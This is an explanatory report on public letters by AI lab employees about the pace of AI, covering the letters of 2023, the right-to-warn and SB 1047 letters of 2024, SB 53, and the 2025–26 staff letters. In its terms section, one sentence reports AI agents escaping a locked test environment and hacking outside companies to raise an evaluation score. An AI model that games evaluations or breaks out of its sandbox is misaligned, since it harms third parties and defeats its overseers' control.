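# Open letters by AI company employees on the pace of AI development

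## What an employee letter on AI's pace is, and the public letters of 2023

An employee letter on the pace of AI is a public statement by current or former AI company employees about how fast the technology should advance and under what safeguards. Such letters have appeared since 2023. The largest, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development in case that becomes necessary. Employees of the leading AI companies published it on 28 July 2026, and five days later the programmer Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signers in *Open letters about AI development*. These letters draw notice because the signers work with systems the public has not yet seen, and because many of them hold shares in the companies they want restrained.

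The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's head of mission alignment, among the signers of July 2026. Two months earlier, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Achiam had confirmed that his stake in the company was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). Such a stake makes a call for restraint easier to believe, because the signer seems to speak against his own interest, but it proves less than it first appears to. A slowdown that bound every competitor would hurt an established lab far less than one it undertook alone, and might even protect its lead.

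Outsiders have no good way to check what the signers know. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote, in a comment that Zvi reproduces, that he used to wish big training gains were easier to find and now rather wishes they were harder. Nobody outside the company can see the results that changed his mind.

### Terms

Frontier AI companies, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They train a model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns from very large amounts of data. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the lab rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. A company can halt one stage and continue the other, so an announcement that it has "paused training" may refer to only one of them.

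In automated AI research, AI systems design, code, run and judge AI experiments with less and less human labour. If those systems build better ones, which build better ones still, the result is recursive self-improvement. The loop is full when no human takes part. A fast loop would leave people little time to catch misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. They did so to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

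Outsiders seldom get to watch such work. One exception is an embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Employees may not be free to talk, because some have signed non-disparagement agreements, contract clauses that forbid current or former employees to criticise the company.

People most often confuse the terms for slowing down. A pause stops an activity, usually the training of models above some level of capability. Pacing means deliberately setting the speed of AI progress across all the leading developers, which includes slowing it but doesn't require a halt. In a unilateral slowdown, one company or country slows while its rivals do not. A single company can also pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the July break-ins had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, but Anthropic and Google did not have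 to do the same.

Axios likened the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma of game theory. Suppose that a lab ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, like this:

- it races while the others slow down
- everyone slows down
- everyone races
- it slows down while the others race

With this ranking, the lab does better by racing, whatever the others do. If every lab reasons this way, they all race, although each would prefer that they all slow down. This is the argument for pacing rather than relying on unilateral slowdowns. Pacing requires ways to agree on a speed and to check that everyone keeps to it. The signers of 2026 asked for help developing these tools, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder, an AI news site, described the request as one for the ability to brake.

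### How a letter can work

A letter can put pressure on the signers' own management. Labs depend on a fairly small number of people they cannot easily replace, and those people can embarrass the company, refuse work or leave. The amount of pressure depends on how many sign, how senior they are, and whether management believes they would leave.

Employees can also use a letter to ask a government to act. This suits the problem of pace because a government can bind every company under its jurisdiction at once, so none of them has to accept the disadvantage of slowing alone. Another reason to involve government, according to Penington, is that companies would raise antitrust issues if they arranged a slowdown among themselves. But employees' only leverage over a government is their credibility, since officials don't lose staff by ignoring them.

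The remaining effect is on the signers and their peers. Many engineers may worry privately about the pace of AI development while assuming that their colleagues, or engineers at rival companies, do not. A public list of names quickly makes the worry common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. He added that he would like labs to begin designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved.

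How much common knowledge can achieve depends on what the labs want. In a prisoner's dilemma it changes little, since a lab that knows its rivals would like to slow down still gains by racing past them. In an assurance game, a lab would rather slow down together with the others than race ahead alone, perhaps because its managers fear losing control of the result. Only doubt about the others then keeps it racing, and a credible list of signatures could remove some of that doubt. The labs' public statements do not show which game they are in, and a lab that intended to race would have reason to claim that it preferred a joint slowdown.

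### The pause letter of March 2023

The first of the three prominent letters of 2023 came mostly from outside the labs. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found. Dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, it called on all labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

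In support of its position, the institute cited OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit the growth of the computing power used to create new models. The institute agreed and said that point had come.

The scope of the proposed pause was unclear. The letter covered systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, while the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, referred to models "larger" than GPT-4. A smaller model can be more capable, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so a rival could not be sure whether the pause applied to its next model. The FAQs stated more clearly that the institute did not want to ban all AI research or products already on the market. Altman objected that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as Fortune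 (2023) reported.

On 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's page later showed 31,810. Hardly any of the signers were people who would have had to pause their own work. Fortune (2023) found nobody from OpenAI on the list on 30 March, while the institute was still vetting new names. An informal count in the following weeks found seven research scientists and engineers at DeepMind, none at Anthropic and probably none at OpenAI.

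No lab announced a pause in the six months that followed, and no government imposed a moratorium. Because so few employees had signed the letter, it put almost no internal pressure on management, and the institute had no other leverage over the companies. The letter failed to achieve what it asked for, though not every signer judged it by that standard. One explained at the time that he had signed to get governments and the public thinking about regulation, and might not have signed if he had expected an actual pause.

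### The extinction statement of May 2023

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signers held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no policy, addressee or date. The center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously.

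More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the sentence when it came out on 30 May, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. This time the signers included the heads of the three best-known labs: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, its technology chief Mira Murati and its co-founders Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba also signed. Meta's leaders did not, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

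Signing this sentence did not require a chief executive to stop training the next model. That helps explain who signed, and it makes the list limited evidence of the signers' willingness to slow down. The statement did put on record that the people running the labs regarded extinction as a risk worth naming, which made it harder to dismiss the worry as an outsider's fantasy. Amodei, Sutskever, Schulman and Zaremba also signed the 2026 letter, as did Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, who had signed in 2023 as professors at Berkeley and had since taken posts at Meta and Google.

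Zvi describes a tradeoff in which the more a letter says, and the more explicitly it says it, the fewer important people will sign. The two letters of spring 2023 seem to sit at opposite ends of this tradeoff. One made a precise demand and drew few insiders, while the other was a single sentence signed by nearly all the lab chiefs. Two cases cannot establish the rule, especially as the letters also had different organisers. Staff may also find it safer to sign a letter that their chief executive has signed.

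### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

This report includes the last letter of the year as an example of employees with leverage over management, although the letter had nothing to do with the pace of AI.

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. By Monday a letter to the directors was circulating among staff. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the full text. The signers told the directors that they lacked "the competence to oversee OpenAI" and had never given written evidence for their allegations against Altman. They wanted the directors to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", reinstate Altman and Brockman, and then all resign. Otherwise, they wrote, they would leave "imminently" for a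 new Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them there was a position for every OpenAI employee.

The text does not include the number of signers, and press counts rose through the day. Neowin reported nearly 500. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported more than 700 of roughly 770 employees. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), citing people with direct knowledge, put the count at 747 of 770, or 97%, by the end of Monday. The Associated Press obtained a copy with signatures from a majority of the staff but could not confirm that all of them came from employees, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed.

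The board did not yield at once. The Irish Times reported that the directors were prepared to test whether employees would really quit. Altman still returned as chief executive within days, which met the staff's main demand, but they did not get everything they had asked for. On 30 November Taylor (2023), writing as the new chair of the board, named "Adam and Larry" as his colleagues. Adam D'Angelo was one of the directors whose resignation the staff had demanded, and Hurd was not on the new board.

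Investors were also exploring legal action against the board, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed Altman whether or not he returned, so nobody can say how the directors would have responded to the letter alone. The threat may have been weaker than it looked. Wccftech, relaying other reporting, wrote that Microsoft's promise was only verbal, that some employees felt pressed to sign, and that, according to one employee, nobody wanted to work at Microsoft. But the directors could not count on the threat being weak, and a walkout of even half the staff would have crippled the company.

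Employees had a financial reason to support the demand. Outside investors had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and according to Fortune (2023), the deal was almost certain to fail without Altman. Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2026 that he had signed for another reason, to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Employees who want a slower pace face more obstacles. Success might lower the value of their shares, and leaving for a rival lab would speed up a competitor. Their board could also grant at most a unilateral slowdown, whereas OpenAI's directors in November 2023 could meet the staff's demands by themselves.

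The letter's success also changed who supervised Altman. Tasha McCauley, a director who resigned after his return, testified in 2026 that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what he told it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, told the same jury she had worried about the replacements because they lacked the departing directors' safety experience, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

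## The 2024 letters: a right to warn, and support for California's SB 1047

The 2024 letters had far fewer signers than the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023, which had force because nearly the whole company signed it. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let their staff warn others about risks. In September, more than a hundred people from the leading labs asked California's governor to sign SB 1047, a safety bill that several of their employers opposed. Both letters bear on pace only indirectly, because outsiders depend largely on employees to learn what happens inside a lab.

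### OpenAI's exit agreements

The June letter came out of a dispute over what OpenAI made people sign when they left. Employees of AI companies often receive much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes theirs, in instalments as they work there. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and that those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Former employees who signed could not criticise OpenAI, even using public information, and outsiders could not tell whether their silence meant they had no complaints.

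In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told California's leaders that OpenAI had demanded they give up the right ever to criticise it "under threat of losing millions of dollars in vested equity". William Saunders had worked on the company's technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo on its policy staff. They wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement giving up that right and told Vox so.

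OpenAI retreated within a week of Vox's first report, published on 17 May. Altman replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would change the paperwork. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their non-disparagement obligations, except where the obligation was mutual. The open letter appeared twelve days later, on 4 June, so it cannot have caused the retreat. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* attributes the retreat to a public outcry. At least one of the letter's signers, Kokotajlo, had helped start that outcry by turning down the agreement and talking to a reporter.

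The retreat left confidentiality agreements in place, which forbid employees to disclose the company's private information. After May 2024, most former OpenAI employees could publicly call the company reckless, but they still could not reveal any confidential test results or internal memos that had convinced them.

### The argument of the June letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) begins by affirming the signatories' belief in the technology's benefits. It then lists the risks, which range from deeper inequality to manipulation and misinformation to a loss of control over autonomous systems that could end in human extinction. The letter does not argue for these risks because, it notes, AI companies and governments have already acknowledged them.

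The signers hope that scientists, policymakers and the public can guide the companies to reduce the risks. But they write that the companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and they do not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" are enough to change this. OpenAI had such a structure, a nonprofit board that controlled a for-profit company. Seven months earlier, that board had tried to dismiss Altman and failed.

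The signers also argue that AI companies hold much non-public information about what their systems can and cannot do, how well their protective measures work, and how likely various kinds of harm are. The companies have only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society, and the signers do not trust all of them to volunteer it. Until governments oversee AI companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Yet confidentiality agreements allow those employees to raise concerns only with the companies that may be ignoring the problem. The signers say ordinary whistleblower protection does not help much, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

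California law illustrates this last gap. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, summarises the existing rule as barring employers from retaliating against an employee who reports information to certain bodies with reasonable cause to believe that it discloses a violation of law. Suppose a lab releases a new model even though its own tests show that the model gives real help to someone making a pathogen. If no statute forbids the release, an employee who reports it has not reported a violation, so the rule does not cover them.

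More regulation narrows this gap. Once a law requires a lab to test its models and follow a safety plan, ignoring the plan is illegal, and ordinary whistleblower protections begin to apply. A law like SB 1047 would have addressed part of the June letter's complaint even without a whistleblower clause.

### The four principles

The signers asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

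1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by hindering "any vested economic benefit".
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can take risk-related concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise such concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
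4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The wording about vested benefits covers more than cancelling shares. OpenAI was a private company, and its employees could generally sell their equity only when it arranged a sale. Excluding a critic from those sales would punish him almost as effectively as cancelling his shares. "Verifiably" matters too, because an employee who fears his employer has little reason to trust its assurance that a hotline is anonymous.

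The signers' most demanding request is conditional protection for people who publish confidential information. They say employees should not release such information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns exists, should use it first. Until then, employees should remain free to go to the public. This gives companies a reason to create such a process, because leaks are harder to justify once it exists.

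The signers did not settle who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. An employee might conclude that the process failed because the board heard his concern and disagreed, while a company could keep a complaint under review for a year and maintain that the process was still running. An independent organisation could perhaps rule on such disputes, but in the letter its role is to receive concerns. The trade-secret proviso also only partly guards against harm from public disclosure, since the evidence an employee wants to show may be details of how a model could help an attacker.

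### Who signed, and how people responded

TIME reported that eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at either company. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind.

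That pattern fits the signers' claim that they feared retaliation. It also weakened the letter, since readers could not tell how senior the anonymous signers were or what they had worked on. Four people were well under one per cent of OpenAI's staff, and management could easily do without them. Some of the letter's authority came instead from three endorsers outside the companies: Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had both won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

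OpenAI responded the day the letter was published, saying it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline for employees and its Safety and Security Committee. The board had formed the committee a week earlier with Altman as a member, so employees who brought it concerns about leadership decisions would have been reporting them to one of the people responsible. Neither the hotline nor the committee gave staff the independent recipient for concerns that the signers wanted, and no leading lab adopted the four principles as written.

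Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported the letter as a demand for transparency and whistleblower protection. A day later, Axios' *Open letters can't slow AI's juggernaut* (2024) predicted that it would be "as ineffectual as the last one", because the leading AI makers had raised enormous sums to build faster and signatures would not change their course. This was a sound forecast about pace, but the signers had not asked anyone to slow down, and protecting employees who speak burdens a company much less than delaying a model.

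Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* placed the letter in a cycle familiar from other technology companies. A company prioritizes the teams that study its products' harms until executives lose interest and commercial incentives take over. The company gradually cuts the teams' funding, and some of their members speak out. It then dissolves what remains of the teams and announces that the work is now everyone's responsibility. The newsletter's earlier examples were Frances Haugen, the Meta whistleblower, and Google's ethics team after Timnit Gebru's firing.

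*The Open Letter*, from CASMI, a research centre on AI safety at Northwestern University, objected more harshly that the former employees were worried about "a piece of paper they signed" when they should have been warning people about bias, misinformation and loss of control. This is a little unfair, because what they signed helped determine which warnings they could give. Still, the employees' letter revealed no new facts about dangerous models or skipped tests, so it gave no new evidence to readers who doubted that anything was wrong inside the labs.

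### The letter reaches the California legislature

Legislative staff in Sacramento quoted the letter within two weeks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, opens with three paragraphs from it. The staff misdated the letter by two days and credited only OpenAI employees, but they tied it directly to the bill. The signers had complained of "weak obligations" to share information about risk, and the committee wrote that the bill "seeks to strengthen those obligations".

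So lawmakers knew of the letter and used it to justify SB 1047. There is less reason to think that the letter led to the bill or its whistleblower protection. State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047 with a whistleblower clause in February 2024, and the state Senate had approved the bill by 32 votes to 1 before the hearing.

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, about ten times as many as any model then in existence had used. In the version before the committee, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol before training such a model, and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general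 could sue developers that broke the rules.

In June, the bill's whistleblower clause protected employees who told the attorney general that a developer was out of compliance. By late August, as Saunders and Kokotajlo described the bill, it protected those who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This came closer to what the June signers wanted, because a model can be dangerous even when its developer has followed every rule. The committee had noted in June that Wiener meant to keep working on the whistleblower provisions. The letter may have influenced the change, but Wiener had other supporters who cared about whistleblowers, and the timing alone does not show how much either mattered.

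### Two former employees answer OpenAI

OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047 in August, saying that the bill would slow innovation and that it preferred to leave the subject to the federal government. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* reports that OpenAI's letter to lawmakers also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from Silicon Valley, who warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California.

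Saunders and Kokotajlo replied on 22 August in their letter to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. They argued that leaving California would not help a company, because the bill covered anyone doing business in the state. They also said that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and had not left Europe. California could not wait for Congress, they wrote, because congressional leaders had said they would not pass meaningful AI regulation.

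Their main argument was that OpenAI and other AI developers had already agreed to most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. The bill, they wrote, would make developers show the public that they were keeping those commitments and hold them accountable if they were not. If that is right, the bill would have added little work for a company that kept its word. But a legal duty also brings the risk of lawsuits over what counts as a reasonable precaution, and a company can sincerely follow a practice without wanting a court to judge how well it does so.

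The two men also gave some of the details that critics had found lacking in June. They said that OpenAI's technology had been deployed in India in violation of the company's internal safety procedures, that the company had suffered a major security breach while claiming to have strict controls, and that it had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. The press had already reported all three incidents, so the signers were confirming them rather than disclosing secrets.

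### The employee letter of September 2024

By September both houses had passed SB 1047, and Newsom had until the end of the month to sign or veto it. On 9 September a group of current and former lab employees published a short statement supporting the bill. They wrote that the most powerful AI models "may soon pose severe risks", such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. They considered it "feasible and appropriate" for frontier AI companies to test for severe harms and put reasonable safeguards in place.

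The signers' most useful contribution was probably to say that the bill's requirements were "feasible". Many academics and campaigners had already told Newsom that AI was dangerous. Opponents of the bill said its requirements would drive companies away, and people who built and tested the models were well placed to say whether companies could meet them.

Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) counted around 120 signers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, while Tech.co reported 113. They included Hinton, who used to work at Google, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems before he resigned that May. Saunders, Kokotajlo and Rob Keele, the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI, also signed.

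The San Francisco Standard, as cited by Tech.co, counted 37 signers, about a third of the list, who worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The count separates them from the anonymous signers, so they apparently gave their names, which no current OpenAI employee had done in June. Perhaps people were bolder because the equity threat had ended. It may also be easier to support a bill that has passed both houses than to accuse one's employer of silencing its staff.

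The companies were divided over the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that Meta told lawmakers it would "deter AI innovation in California", and that Google said it would make the state one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Anthropic asked for changes and got some of them. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, although parts of it still seemed "concerning or ambiguous". Musk supported the bill. Anthropic and xAI employees who signed were therefore roughly in line with management, so the 37 are a better guide than the full list to how many people were willing to contradict their employers.

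Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) acknowledged that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about the threats from AI. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he would not accept a solution that was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He also objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. Labs may well be able to test their largest models, but the employees' statement did not address the danger from smaller ones.

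The bill also had opponents with more political power than the signers, who had only their expertise. These opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House; San Francisco's mayor; the US Chamber of Commerce; and more than 130 startup founders who had signed a letter with the startup investor Y Combinator.

### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to study how the state should regulate frontier models. The group published its final report in June 2025. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that relies mainly on transparency. The law took effect at the start of 2026.

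The July 2025 version addressed the June 2024 letter's legal complaint by protecting employees who had reasonable cause to believe that a large developer's activities posed a "catastrophic risk", even if the developer had broken no law. The committee's analysis defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Employees could report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and the developer could not use a contract to stop them.

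That version also made retaliation harder to defend in court. An employee first had to show that his report was more likely than not a contributing factor in his dismissal, for example. The developer then had to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps the employee because the employer holds most of the evidence about its own motives. A court could also order temporary relief during the case, and it had to consider whether refusing would deter other employees from speaking.

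SB 53 requires large developers to set up an internal process for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and pass reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director, the company must keep it from that director. This process resembles the anonymous channel that the 2024 signers asked for, but it does not include an independent organisation. The law has nothing comparable to their request that staff be free to take confidential information to the public when other processes fail.

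The signed law is narrower still in whom it protects, covering employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and comes across a danger by chance may not be covered.

The letters receive little credit for SB 53 in the documents. The committee had opened its synopsis of SB 1047 with the employees' words, but in its synopsis of SB 53 it credited the governor's working group and mentioned neither letter. When Newsom signed the bill, two of the group's leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, described it as a step towards the "trust but verify" principles in their report (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). But the report cannot be the only source of the whistleblower provisions, because Wiener had carried the idea over from SB 1047 and put such protections into SB 53 in February 2025, four months before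 the final report appeared. The June 2024 letter's most likely contribution was helping to keep attention on the subject while Wiener looked for a version that Newsom would sign.

### The federal bill and the companies' own policies

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a breach of federal law or a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and no employment contract could waive these rights. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025.

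The bill closes the gap between unlawful and merely dangerous conduct that the 2024 signers described, but Grassley's interest is easier to trace to OpenAI's contracts than to their letter. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained about the contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and in August Grassley questioned Altman about them. The open letter and the complaint came out of the same dispute, so it is hard to say how much either contributed to Grassley's interest.

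Some companies changed their rules during the same months. In July 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had used non-disparagement agreements with some departing employees, and promised not to enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. A public challenge on the discussion forum LessWrong prompted this more directly than the June letter did. In October, Anthropic added a similar promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, along with a process for staff to report breaches of the policy anonymously. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy the same month, after several senators asked how its employees could report problems.

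These policies match the letter's requests on criticism and anonymous reporting fairly well, and both companies adopted them after it appeared. Some influence is therefore plausible, though by then the companies also faced pressure for the same changes from the press, the senators and the complaint to the regulator. A company can also rewrite its own policy at any time. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has limited this for the large developers it covers by requiring them to maintain an anonymous reporting channel.

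## Staff letters on rollout and military use, 2025 and 2026

The next two large staff letters dealt with how companies use AI rather than how fast labs make it more capable. In November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees objected to how fast their company was rolling out AI. Three months later, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to keep two limits on military use that the Pentagon wanted removed. Management could grant both groups' requests without a law or a treaty, which should have made their task easier than slowing a whole industry. But the Google and OpenAI employees faced a small version of the problem that makes pacing hard, because each company had reason to fear that its rival would give in first.

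### The Amazon letter

The staff group Amazon Employees for Climate Justice addressed its letter to Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and his senior team. The signers objected to an "aggressive rollout" of AI and predicted that the company's "all-costs-justified, warp-speed approach" would do great damage to democracy, jobs and the planet. They opened with the race among tech leaders to build the most powerful AI, but their complaints were about deployment: the data centres Amazon builds, the tools it makes staff use, the jobs it cuts and the customers it serves. Amazon could continue all of this with its existing models even if every lab stopped training new ones.

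On climate, the signers wrote that Amazon's annual emissions had grown roughly 35% since 2019, despite its commitment to reach net zero by 2040. They expected its plan to spend $150 billion on new data centres to strain water supplies in dry regions and keep coal plants running. On jobs, they cited Jassy's forecast that AI agents would let Amazon employ fewer people. They also reported higher output targets, shorter deadlines and orders to build AI tools for wasteful purposes. On surveillance, they pointed to the return of a tool that lets police request footage from Ring cameras, and to Amazon's cloud services for the Department of Homeland Security and the data company Palantir, which they said powered mass deportation. Much of this was already public, but their account of the workplace would have been the hardest part for outsiders to get elsewhere.

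The signers made three demands:

- Amazon should run all its data centres on additional, local renewable energy around the clock, stop building custom AI that helps oil and gas companies drill faster, and publish a detailed plan for meeting its climate commitments.
- Working groups of non-managers should have a significant say in whether and how their departments use AI, and in any layoffs or hiring freezes that result.
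- Amazon should not supply AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation.

"Additional" energy means new clean power, not power that existing plants already produce. Meeting that standard could delay data centres and so slow the training of models. The signers wanted it because of emissions, not because of any danger from more capable systems.

Amazon Employees for Climate Justice counted 1,039 Amazon employees and 2,436 outside supporters as signatories at the start of December 2025, and 1,235 and 4,034 by April 2026. The outside supporters, who signed a separate solidarity statement, included university students and workers at Microsoft, Google and Meta. Fortune (2025) put Amazon's workforce at about 1.53 million, so fewer than one employee in a thousand had signed.

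The organisers collected contact details to check that each signer worked at Amazon, but promised never to publish names. They listed only job titles and departments, and waited until 1,000 people had signed, which made it harder for managers to identify anyone. The signers include warehouse pickers, delivery drivers, Whole Foods cashiers, principal engineers and a handful of people from Amazon's artificial general intelligence (AGI) unit.

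More than 8,000 Amazon staff signed a letter on the company's emissions in 2019, according to Fortune (2020), and the following January more than 300 publicly criticised its climate record under their own names and job titles, although they said company policy put their jobs at risk. The 2025 signers took less personal risk, but readers had to trust the organisers' account of who had signed.

*Amazon Employees Say Its AI Strategy Threatens Jobs and the Environment* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Amazon responded by defending its climate and AI investments. The company does not appear to have granted any of the three demands, and it moved in the opposite direction on military work. By May 2026, Amazon was one of several companies that had accepted broad terms for military use of their AI, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

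That same month, Amazon's shareholders were considering a proposal similar to part of the first demand. As You Sow's *Vote Yes* (2026) urged them to support a request for a report on how Amazon would meet its climate commitments while building data centres for AI. But SEC correspondence (2025) shows that a group of shareholders had submitted the same request for the 2025 meeting, so the idea predates the employees' letter.

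The organisers' goals were more modest than their demands. They hoped to start a more serious conversation about AI. They also wrote that enough signatures and public attention might force Amazon's leaders to respond "in some way", and they did get a response.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In a January 2026 memorandum, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ordered its officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. The department was also in a hurry, though to adopt AI rather than to improve it. *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, quotes the memorandum as saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

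Anthropic already supplied its model Claude to the military, but insisted that it not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that a promise of lawful use would not rule out such surveillance. Government agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He also considered current models too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons.

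On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth threatened to use the act to compel the company to provide its technology if Amodei refused. The Pentagon also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would restrict military contractors' use of its products. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

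### The text and signers of We Will Not Be Divided

The open letter *We Will Not Be Divided* appeared the same day. Its signers accused the Pentagon of retaliating against Anthropic and of pressing Google and OpenAI to agree to what Anthropic had refused. They urged the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They did not ask their companies to give up all military work.

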